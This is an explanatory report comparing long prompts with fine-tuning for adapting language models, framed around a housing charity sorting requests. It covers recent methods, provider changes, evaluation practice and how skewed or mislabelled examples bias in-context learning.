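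On average over several benchmarks, cartridges matched the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory, and the chip could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The researchers used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. They also trained a cartridge on a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang grammar book, almost four times the 8-billion-weight model's limit. This cartridge scored 11 chrF points higher than a prompt containing the book's first 130,000 tokens and matched a prompt containing a hand-picked 60,000-token selection.

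The questions are essential. When the researchers trained a cartridge only to predict the text, it memorised it perfectly but made the model worse at answering other kinds of questions. Training LoRA weights on the same questions was less effective than training a cartridge. As the researchers increased the size of the LoRA weights, the model's MMLU score dropped from 54.7% to 45.3%, whereas with cartridges it dropped only to 54.3%.

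Training one cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100s. That much computation is worthwhile for a manual that thousands of people consult, but hardly so if the manual changes every week. Training also requires direct access to the model's cache, which the researchers had because they ran open models themselves.

### Training on rules and sentences

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) changes the model's weights instead. It needs the text and only three sample questions. It relies on the fact that most rules in a manual are irrelevant to any given case.

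1. A model splits the text into separate rules.
2. A second model chooses a few rules that could plausibly apply together, and an instruction-following model writes a question to which they would apply, using the three samples as a guide.
3. The instruction-following model goes through all the rules and keeps only those the question really needs.
4. It answers the question with just those rules in its prompt.
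5. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the same answer with no rules in its prompt.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to work out the exact price of a basket under 30 shop discount rules, some of which depended on the customer, the goods or the total. With SIEVE it did 37.7% better, in relative terms, than with all 30 rules in its prompt, but it was still right only about 36% of the time after training on 8,000 generated questions. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped the prompted version a good deal, but the researchers had turned it off.

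The third step seems to account for most of the improvement. Training on questions from the real test generator, with all 30 rules left in the prompt that produced the answers, gave 27% accuracy. Training on generated questions, with only the relevant rules in that prompt, gave 34%. This suggests a cheaper way to improve accuracy without training, which is to select the relevant rules first and prompt with only those.

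On a second task, with about 20,000 tokens of basketball trading rules, SIEVE roughly matched the full prompt. On Kalamang it did worse than the full prompt, but its chrF score of 24.5 was higher than the 19.1 that Asawa and colleagues got from a cartridge. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that cartridges could match a prompt on Kalamang, but they used a different model, and their cartridges kept improving with more training. Asawa and colleagues used 16,000 generated questions for both methods, which may have been too few for the cartridge.

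SIEVE also depends on the model being able to use the rules before training. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of the shopping baskets right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

The third method, in *LIFT* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the simplest. It splits a long text into sentences, has a large model write five or ten questions and answers about each one, and uses LoRA to train a smaller model on them. The smaller model then answers questions without seeing the text. One of the paper's examples shows why the questions help. A passage says that a religious order has its main seat at a university, "albeit not its official headquarters, which are in Rome". When asked where the headquarters are, a model trained on the raw passage named the university, while one trained on questions and answers about the passage said Rome.

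On questions that required information from across a long document, Llama 3 8B scored 27.3% with LIFT and 15.4% with a prompt, but the prompt held only as much of the document as fitted into the model's window of 8,000 tokens. The experiment shows that LIFT is better than cutting off most of a document, but not that it is better than a prompt containing the whole document, which any leading model can now read. Training on the raw text alone scored 25.2%, so adding the written questions raised the score by only 2 points, compared with 19 points when the answer was in specific sentences.

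LIFT's most useful result for a busy office may be its speed. It writes questions and trains at the same time, so it could begin answering within ten seconds for an 8,000-token text. For a 128,000-token text, training and answering together took less time than using a long prompt once the answer was longer than about 1,000 tokens. A category name is a few tokens long, so the charity would save time only by asking many questions about the same text.

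### Choosing by bits saved

The experiments so far compare the two routes on particular tasks. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to compare them on any data, by measuring how much each one improves the model's predictions on questions it hasn't seen. The measure is the number of bits saved:

gain = log₂ [ p(answer with the data) / p(answer without the data) ]

Suppose a model with no examples gives the right category a probability of 1/8. If the examples raise this to 1/2, they save 2 bits, whether they are in the prompt or the weights. Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain always has three parts:

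average gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

"Bits stored" is the information about the answer in the model's cache or new weights. "Prior repair" is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for example by showing it that a fifth of requests concern rent arrears. Examples can do this even if they reveal nothing about the new request, which is why demonstrations with random labels sometimes help. "Decoding loss" is what the model loses by making poor use of the information it has.

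If all the data fits in the context window, a standard model's cache contains all the information in it, so fine-tuning can't store more. Fine-tuning can then outperform prompting only by making better use of the data, and its average advantage can't exceed the prompt's decoding loss.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 104,194 weights. Each task had a simple hidden linear rule relating eight inputs to an output, and the model received between 4 and 1,024 examples. The prompt window held only the last 8 or 16. When all the examples fitted, prompting did better than fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test question, each a block of 16 further examples, and every attempt at fine-tuning made the model worse. Once the window was full, prompting stopped improving, while the gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with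 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024. Fine-tuning first beat prompting at 128 examples with the window of 8 and at 256 with the window of 16, in both cases sixteen times what the window could hold.

The factor of sixteen doesn't show that fine-tuning a large language model is pointless below 16 million tokens. The researchers had trained their small model to learn exactly this kind of rule from its prompt, so it wasted very little of what it read, with an estimated decoding loss of 0.27 to 0.43 bits. General language models read many kinds of material they weren't specifically prepared for. When Chlon and Huang tested GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, on passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even though the passages fitted into the model's window.

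The limit on fine-tuning's advantage does apply to larger models, because the proof doesn't depend on size. It also helps interpret the long-prompt tests. In the alphabetical test, the whole list was in the prompt every time, so the failures came from poor use of the text rather than missing information. Tasks like that leave room for training to help, although the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Sorting leaves less room, because a leading model already makes good use of its examples.

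Chlon and Huang also describe a test for choosing between two models without knowing any of these quantities. It works like a series of bets in which the tester starts with $1 and, for each new question, bets part of the money that the prompted model will give the right answer a higher probability than the fine-tuned one. If the prompted model is no better on average, the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, so a tester who reaches $40 can stop and choose the prompt. A second series of bets does the same for fine-tuning. In 64,000 trials with GPT-2, the test picked the better method 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times, and it reached no decision in the rest. In simulations where one method was better by half a bit per question, the test typically needed 127 questions.

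The charity could hold back a few hundred of its sorted requests for this, if its provider reveals the probabilities behind each answer. But the method with the best probabilities doesn't always make the fewest mistakes. On one dataset of speech sounds, the model that saved more bits was slightly less accurate than the other model. If the charity uses only the top category, it should count the errors too.

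## Who can adapt a model without engineers

The fourth premise is that people without engineers can adapt a model by writing a long prompt. A caseworker who has never programmed can paste a few hundred requests already sorted into categories into a chat window, add a new one, and get a plausible category for it within a minute or so. But getting categories the charity can rely on takes longer, and most of the extra work is the same whether the examples go into a prompt or a training file.

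### The work on each route

To fine-tune a model, the charity can either send its examples to a provider that trains and runs the model, or download an open model and train and run it itself. In the table below, the steps for a provider's service follow OpenAI's *Model optimization*.

| Task | Long prompt | Fine-tuning through a provider | Fine-tuning an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean examples | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
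| Format them | Paste as plain text | Convert to a JSONL file | Convert to whatever the training program reads |
| Choose settings | Pick a model | Pick a model and a training method | Also set the number of passes, the size of each weight adjustment and the width of LoRA |
| Train | Nothing to do | Upload the file and wait | Rent a suitable chip and run the program |
| Host the model | Provider does it | Provider does it | Rent a machine for as long as the model is in use |
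| Measure errors | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Update | Edit the text and test again | Train again and test again | Train again, replace the model and test again |

A long prompt removes the need for training, hosting and nearly all of the formatting, but providers' fine-tuning services had already made these fairly easy. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), a developer only had to open a dashboard, click "create" and pick the model from a menu. The fiddly part was the JSONL file, in which each line is one example in a strict notation and a missing quotation mark can spoil the upload. Someone comfortable with spreadsheets could learn that, or have a chatbot do the conversion. Training an open model is harder, and a charity without engineers would probably have to hire somebody to do it.

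The charity has to choose its examples carefully whether it fine-tunes a model or writes a long prompt. If it exports its latest 1,000 requests in February, the sample will have too many about broken boilers and damp and too few about summer problems. With 40 categories, the average category has 25 examples, but a rare one such as harassment by a landlord might have three. Somebody also has to remove names and duplicates and correct requests that staff filed wrongly, which takes more than eight hours at half a minute per request.

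The long prompt also poses a technical difficulty. The million-token windows and the discounts for cached text are available to software that calls the model directly, so the charity needs a short program. A leading model can write one, but the caseworker still has to run it and notice if it goes wrong. Chat apps need no program, but some can't take all 1,000 requests at once. A caseworker who uploads everything to a project in the Claude app may also be using retrieval without knowing it.

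### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on August 20, 2024, at $25 per million training tokens. For the first month, every organisation could train on a million tokens a day for free, which would have covered two training runs a day on the charity's examples, with three passes in each run. OpenAI told developers that a few dozen examples could give strong results, and promised to keep investing in ways to customise its models.

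Less than two years later, it began to shut the service down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- From May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI could not start.
- From July 2, 2026, customers could train only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job.

A fine-tuned model is retired along with its underlying model, which can happen quite soon. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of the April 2025 GPT-4.1 nano, about 18 months after that model's release. Prompt users also face retirements, normally with at least six months' notice, but they can keep their prompts. After January, OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will be unable to train a replacement there.

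OpenAI told developers by email that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). Whether prompting is cheaper depends on how many questions a customer asks, and OpenAI earns more from a long prompt than from a short one. Demand may also have fallen because the newest models on OpenAI's list for fine-tuning date from April 2025, so customers had to choose between training an old model and prompting a much better one. Many would have chosen the prompt even if fine-tuning the new model would have served them best.

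OpenAI still lists reasons to fine-tune. Training can use more examples than fit in a prompt, makes each question cheaper and faster to answer, and can make a small model good enough at one task. It also avoids sending sensitive examples with every request, which probably matters most to a charity handling people's housing problems.

OpenAI also scheduled three tools useful to prompt writers to shut down on November 30, 2026: its Evals platform, which ran test questions and graded the answers; Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling a multi-step assistant; and reusable prompts, which customers stored and edited in a dashboard. OpenAI advises customers to move stored prompts into their application code, which doesn't help people who have none. It directs Evals users to a testing tool called Promptfoo, and Agent Builder users to either a programmers' toolkit or ChatGPT Workspace Agents.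 For non-programmers, then, long prompts have become the main way to adapt an OpenAI model, but testing them has become a little harder.

In May 2026, Sawers found that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock, cloud services where the provider does the training. Anyone can also fine-tune an open model with LoRA. But even specialists can lack the skill to do it well. Sawers quotes Jeremy Howard, who helped invent the modern method of fine-tuning language models, as saying in 2023 that "I still don't know how to fine tune language models properly" and that he had met nobody who felt they did.

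### Companies that still train their own models

While small customers were losing access to fine-tuning, some large companies took on more ambitious training. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information as well as news, announced its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. The day before, the legal software maker Harvey had launched a model built on the Chinese open model Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

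Thomson Reuters started with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said in an interview for *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). The models improved on the tasks the company trained them for and got worse at other things. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gives a likely reason, citing research on specialised fine-tuning in which models' ability to follow instructions declined before their knowledge of the world did. Legal work depends heavily on that ability, since an answer has to respect a jurisdiction, a house style and a client's wishes at once.

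The company therefore adjusted all the weights of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 in several stages, mixing in general material to protect the model's other skills. The company's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), compares the result with the original model and with Claude Opus 4.8. Scores are percentages.

| Tests | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
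| All benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

These tests, which the company ran itself, suggest that it largely solved the problem it had with LoRA, although coding still suffered. They also show Thomson matching, on legal tasks, a general model that any law firm could rent, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. The case for training is easier to make on price and control than on accuracy. Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles about 5 to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals, mainly going through large collections of contracts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some smaller models, handle the rest.

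The final training run of the large model cost less than $450,000 in computing, according to Chen and colleagues. That was about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole effort, which Thomson Reuters (2026) describes as covering both talent and compute. Hron put the team at about 30 scientists and engineers. Most of the money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company expects to reuse, and some paid for legal experts. Senior lawyers spent months working full-time on lists of what a correct answer to a hard question must contain. In Kardos-Nyheim's example, a plausible-looking answer has nine of the fifteen components that a good answer needs.

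Other companies had different reasons to train. Lorica reports that C3 AI, a business software company, has its own programming system, which doesn't appear in public training data. Models that could only search for relevant material passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding tools and agents raised that to about 60% for the leading models, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 AI decided to fine-tune its own models. The 11% result came from retrieval, so a prompt containing the complete documentation might have scored higher.

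Cursor, which makes a code editor, builds its Composer model by training Kimi K2.5 in an environment with tools like those in its product. Cisco continued training a small Llama model on billions of tokens about cybersecurity. Reddit took an easier route with Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and the tools to train them further. Unlike the charity, all of these companies have far more data than would fit into a prompt, enough questions to justify the cost of training, or both.

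### Non-programmers writing prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of people writing prompts, has a discouraging title, but later findings are more mixed.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the charity's task. The researchers asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers an answer key for that person. Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One tool learned from comments they labelled, another followed rules about keywords, and the third gave their written instructions to a version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

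The researchers measured precision, the share of removed comments that the participant really wanted to remove, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This table shows how much higher or lower the prompted filters scored after 15 minutes, in percentage points.

| Prompting compared with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
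|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Writing rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |

Only the differences in recall and F1 are statistically significant. Prompting reached 95% of its best F1 within five minutes on average, but its accuracy was no higher than that of the other tools, so the prompted filters must have wrongly removed about as many extra comments as they rightly caught. Similarly, a caseworker who wrote a prompt to pick out urgent requests could be pleased that it found more of them without noticing how many ordinary requests it had also marked urgent.

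After the first few minutes, participants had trouble improving their prompts. They tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment to their prompts instead of making existing instructions more precise, which they found harder. One person couldn't get the model to distinguish a threat from an innocent use of the word "shoot". Another pasted in a comment she wanted to remove, and the model still let it through. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research found something similar with chatbots, where people often achieved about 80% of what they wanted and then struggled with the rest.

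Current models would probably misread fewer instructions than GPT-4 did. The labelling tool was also a small conventional classifier that learned from whatever a participant could label in 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't compare prompting with fine-tuning a language model on 1,000 examples. Still, it gives a reason to think a long prompt would suit the charity. Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say what made it unwanted, and several copied examples into their prompts. The charity's staff are in the same position with "rent arrears" and "risk of eviction", and they have already labelled examples.

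Training can improve people's prompts, though the evidence is thin. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) gave engineering students eight small puzzles. Each showed some inputs and outputs, and the student had to describe the rule well enough for a model to write a working program. Students solved fewer than half at first. Some then had a 45-minute lesson on writing such prompts, and the rest had one on reading code.

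Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points among the 28 students who studied prompting and by 1.1 among the other 27. The researchers' best estimate of the lesson's benefit was three quarters of a puzzle, but the range of plausible values just includes zero. The first author also taught every session. Describing a rule to produce a program is harder in some ways than pasting in sorted requests, so the scores are weak evidence about the charity. The confidence results are more informative. Confidence rose by 35.4 points on a 100-point scale in the prompting group and by 21.9 in the code-reading group. The code-reading group's prompts had hardly improved, so feeling able to write a good prompt is a poor guide to whether the prompt is good.

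*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, warns that the same prompt can give different answers on different attempts, and that slight rewording may also change the answers. If someone at the charity tidies up the instructions, the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

### Checking the answers

Teams with engineers also find data and testing difficult. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). Three people designed and programmed it, and experienced educators supplied example conversations for fine-tuning and helped judge the results. The educators grew tired of producing examples, so the team added artificial ones to make up the number. The educators also struggled to write criteria for a good answer,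 partly because they knew little about how such models work. With a long prompt, the team could have skipped the training run, but the educators would have had much the same work to do.

Judging a model's writing can take a lot of work. *LLARS* (2026) describes a project in online counselling that tested how small a model could be and still write acceptable subject lines for counselling emails. Five professionals and a language model each rated 253 subject lines from 11 models, giving 1,518 ratings in all. The professionals' 1,265 ratings would take more than ten hours at half a minute each. Sorting is easier to check, because the charity can compare each answer with the category its staff chose.

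A caseworker can do this with a spreadsheet. She sets aside some sorted requests, keeps them out of the prompt, gives them to the model without their categories, and counts the matches. The uncertainty in the result depends on the number of requests tested, n, and the share the model gets right, p:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the model gets 180 out of 200 requests right, its accuracy is 90%, give or take about 4 points, so a 2-point difference between two versions of the prompt could easily be luck. Getting the margin down to 2 points takes about 860 requests, which would leave only 140 for the prompt. But new requests arrive every day. If staff keep sorting them by hand for about the first nine weeks, the charity can use those as the test instead, and they will be similar to the requests the model will soon handle.

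An overall figure can hide a serious problem. Two hundred test requests average only five per category, which is too few to tell whether the model can recognise harassment by a landlord. The caseworker should also read the mistakes, because misfiling an eviction notice under general advice does far more harm than misfiling a damp complaint under repairs.

The answer key also contains errors. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten and differed by nearly two points on average. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Thomson Reuters treats a drop in agreement as a sign that the instructions are unclear. The charity could have two caseworkers separately sort the same hundred requests and discuss the ones they file differently. If they agree on only 90, a model that matches one of them 90% of the time may already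 be as good as the categories allow.

However, colleagues can agree and still be wrong. If the whole office has learned to file requests from people with foreign names as less urgent, the prompt and the answer key will both reflect that habit, and a model that copies it will get a perfect score.

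## How skewed examples shift a model's answers

A model picks up an office's bad filing habits from the examples in its prompt. The examples can also mislead it when the office has done nothing wrong, so it helps to distinguish four faults that a set of examples can have.

| Fault | What it means | How it could arise at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced labels | Some categories are more common in the prompt than among new requests | An export from February has 300 repairs in every 1,000 requests, against 100 over the year |
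| Misleading order | An example's position goes with its category | The last 50 examples all date from the week of a rent rise, and all say "rent arrears" |
| Wrong labels | Examples have a category they shouldn't have | A tired caseworker files an eviction notice under general advice |
| Irrelevant feature | Something that shouldn't matter goes with a category | Staff take down evictions as long phone notes, while repairs arrive through a short web form |

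Only wrong labels involve a filing mistake. With the other faults, staff could check all 1,000 examples and find nothing to correct. Faults can also combine. The former employee filed requests from people with foreign names as less urgent, which left wrong labels in the examples and made an irrelevant feature, the name, a predictor of those labels.

### How evidence for a bad rule adds up

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a way to think about how much a pattern in the examples should matter. Bayesian inference is a method of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. In training, a model reads many kinds of document, and it predicts the next word better if it can work out which kind it is reading. Xie and colleagues argue that it treats a prompt in the same way. Many rules could have produced the examples,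 and the model averages the rules' predictions, giving more weight to the rules that fit:

p(answer | prompt) = the sum over all rules of p(answer | rule, prompt) × p(rule | prompt)

To compare two rules, it is enough to follow the odds between them:

odds after n examples = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability of example i under the biased rule, divided by its probability under the fair one. Suppose the fair rule is to file by need, and the biased rule does the same but treats people with foreign names as less urgent. The biased rule starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and each example multiplies those odds by rᵢ = 1.2. Ten examples raise the odds to about 6 to 1,000, and after 38 the biased rule is more likely than the fair one. If rᵢ is only 1.05, this takes 142 examples. A model could therefore learn this rule from a prompt with hundreds of examples, but hardly from one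 with five or ten.

Real files contain mixed evidence. Suppose the biased employee filed 60% of these clients' requests as less urgent, and a fair colleague would have filed 50%. Each request filed as less urgent then multiplies the odds of the biased rule by 60/50, or 1.2, and each other request multiplies them by 40/50, or 0.8. In the biased employee's files, the odds rise by an average of 2% per request, so it takes about 340 requests to bring odds of 1 to 1,000 up to even. In the fair colleague's files, the odds fall by about 2% per request. Adding examples therefore raises the odds of the biased rule when the skew is consistent and lowers them when an apparent skew is due to chance.

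Multiplying the factors is correct only if the examples are independent, meaning that once the rule is known, one example gives no further information about another. The charity's examples often won't be independent. Five emails from one client about the same leak provide little more evidence than one email, but the formula counts them as five separate pieces of evidence.

Xie and colleagues' proof also requires that the right rule be among those the model could have met in training, and that it differ enough from the alternatives to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. The proof concerns artificial text produced by simple random processes. Models depart from the formula in at least one way. The formula uses multiplication, so the order of the examples should not change the result, but order affected even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained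 on their artificial text.

*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break another Bayesian rule, that a learner's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more example. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers closely mimicked a Bayesian predictor. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how a skew builds up, but the charity can't use it to work out how many examples its own model will tolerate.

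### Label counts and order

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) made the effects of label counts and order widely known. The researchers gave GPT-3 a few film reviews marked positive or negative and asked it to judge new ones. The version with 2.7 billion weights favoured the label that was more common in the prompt, and also labels near the end of the prompt. They call these effects majority label bias and recency bias. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%.

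The same thing happened with questions of fact. With four examples in the prompt, half of the model's answers repeated an answer from those examples, though only a quarter should have.

Their remedy, calibration, measures the tilt and then divides it out. The user keeps the prompt but replaces the new review with "N/A". A neutral model would give each label 50%. With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The corrected probabilities are

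q = softmax(Wp + b), where W = diag(p_N/A)⁻¹ and b = 0

The list p holds the label probabilities for a real review, and p_N/A holds those for "N/A". Multiplying by W divides each probability in p by its counterpart in p_N/A. The softmax function then converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order. For example, the model might give a review 58% for positive and 42% for negative, and give "N/A" 61.8% and 38.2%. Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative.

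Calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With eight film reviews in the prompt, the small GPT-3 went from 54% to 82%. The largest version already scored 96% on the reviews and did not improve, but on TREC, which sorts questions into six categories, it rose from 46% to 67%.

This method has two problems for the charity. It needs the probability of every category, which some providers don't reveal. It also assumes that all categories should be equally likely when the request is blank, but rent arrears is more common than harassment by a landlord. A variant avoids the second problem by multiplying each category's probability by its share over the year and dividing by its share in the prompt. For repairs in the February export, that means multiplying by 10% and dividing by 30%. This works only to the extent that the model follows the shares in its prompt.

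### Newer models and unbalanced prompts

Majority label bias has become weaker since GPT-3. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, repeated the test with four film reviews and found that the bias was weaker in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

But *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) still found the bias in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt contained the same number of skin lesion photographs with the right diagnoses, but the share that were malignant varied. As that share rose, the models called new lesions malignant more often, and the increase was almost linear.

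*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies models that grade other models' answers. Each prompt contained four graded examples in a fixed order, with a "yes" verdict on one, two or three of them. The resulting bias was directional, so an excess of "yes" verdicts and an equal excess of "no" verdicts may not do equal damage. The set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of questions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the verdicts.

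Even one example can have a large effect on a small model. Dikaios and colleagues found that a single demonstration made Phi-4 give the same answer for nearly every item in one dataset of sentence pairs. Most of their models did best when the example's label was "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, but the label had no noticeable effect on Mistral.

Balancing the examples is the obvious remedy, though it doesn't correct wrong labels. The charity also has to decide what counts as balanced. Equal numbers in all 40 categories would limit the prompt to 120 examples, because the charity has only three examples of harassment by a landlord. Xu and colleagues recommend matching each category's share of the examples to its share of the cases the model will handle. For the charity, that means drawing examples from the whole year instead of February, and perhaps adding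 a few more for the rarest categories.

Unbalanced labels may do more harm in training data than in prompts. In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023), supervised training lost up to 15% of its performance as the labels went from fairly balanced to highly unbalanced. Prompting did better than training on all three models when the imbalance was medium or high. Its advantage was largest on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, so the result may not hold for current models.

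### Categories missing from the prompt

Imbalance is most extreme when every example in the prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog to label. Every model labelled at most 12% of the dogs correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the example labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B labelled 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were.

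Liu also examined the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The middle layers indicated the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it with the answer that matched the labels in the prompt.

Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the eight examples were labelled with words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", four models gave the correct answer a probability below 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of the possible answers. He also argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from a mixture of nonsense labels. That argument is less convincing, because a Bayesian learner could reasonably infer that the answer must be one of the labels in the prompt.

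If the charity's 1,000 examples happen to include no case of harassment by a landlord, the model may never choose that category, even if the instructions list it. Calibration doesn't solve this, since it left a gap of 40 points in these tests. The charity would probably see a milder effect, because it would use a model trained for conversation. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the usual chat formatting reduced the gap to 18 points. Liu leaves open whether hundreds of examples would eliminate the gap. The safe course is to include at least a few examples of every category in the prompt.

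### Shuffling a long prompt

Order matters less when a prompt contains hundreds of examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Average accuracy on sorting tasks was between 53% and 54% whether the examples most similar to the new question were placed first, last or at random.

The order of examples can still hurt performance. Bertsch and colleagues found a large loss when they grouped examples by category. Shuffling prevents that loss, but it doesn't change the label counts, the labels or the wording of the examples.

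### Random labels

An early, much-cited study suggested that wrong labels in a prompt's examples have little effect on performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, with two ways of scoring answers. Across 26 datasets, they put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set of possible labels. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

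Even labels that were always wrong usually did better than no examples at all, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source reduced most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what the texts look like, which answers are allowed and how to lay them out.

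Later work has narrowed this conclusion. The random labels still included every permitted answer, and Liu's experiments show that results get much worse when some are missing. The tasks were also familiar ones, such as recognising a hostile message, which a model can do largely from its training. The charity's unwritten boundary between "rent arrears" and "risk of eviction" is unfamiliar, so wrong labels there could do more harm. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, whereas accuracy on the 77 categories of Banking-77 kept rising as hundreds of examples were added.

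Models can also learn from labels that contradict what they know. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which larger models learned reversed labels from the prompt, while smaller ones mostly kept to their prior knowledge. Evidence on small models is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests examples with "positive" and "negative" swapped and concludes that small models can't follow the swap. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned consistently altered labels, such as "non-hate" in place of "hate".

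An organisation with unusual categories needs a model that can learn labels it would not have guessed. But such a model can also learn the organisation's mistakes, so moving to a stronger model may increase the effect of a consistent error in the examples.

Fine-tuning seems to work even better than prompting for teaching a model reversed labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model reads a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the start. With "yes" and "no" reversed, prompting alone did very poorly and fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples. If the labels had been reversed by mistake, the fine-tuned model would have learned the mistake more thoroughly.

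### Errors among hundreds of examples

Models can tolerate many random errors in the examples in a long prompt. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 64, 256 or 1,024 input-output examples from a hidden computer function and asked for its output on a new input. They then replaced between 1/64 and 3/4 of the example outputs with outputs from other examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight outputs were wrong, and the models still did reasonably well when three quarters were wrong.

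*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports a similar limit. The models it tested still performed well when fewer than 25% of the examples had wrong outputs, but notably worse above that level. The decline was steepest on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into Bemba or Ewe, where the models had to rely more on the examples.

In both experiments, the wrong outputs were random, so no single alternative function could explain them, whereas the correct outputs all fitted the same function. In the Bayesian formula, the errors therefore support no particular rival rule.

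A model that looks up similar examples gets much the same protection. Suppose it follows the majority among the five requests most like the new one, and staff misfiled 10% of all requests at random. Even if every mistake named the same wrong category, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With 25% misfiled, it would be wrong about 10% of the time. A category with only one example can't form a majority, so the charity should check its rarest categories first. If staff always misfile a certain kind of request, all five examples will have the same wrong label, and adding more won't help because they will be mislabelled too.

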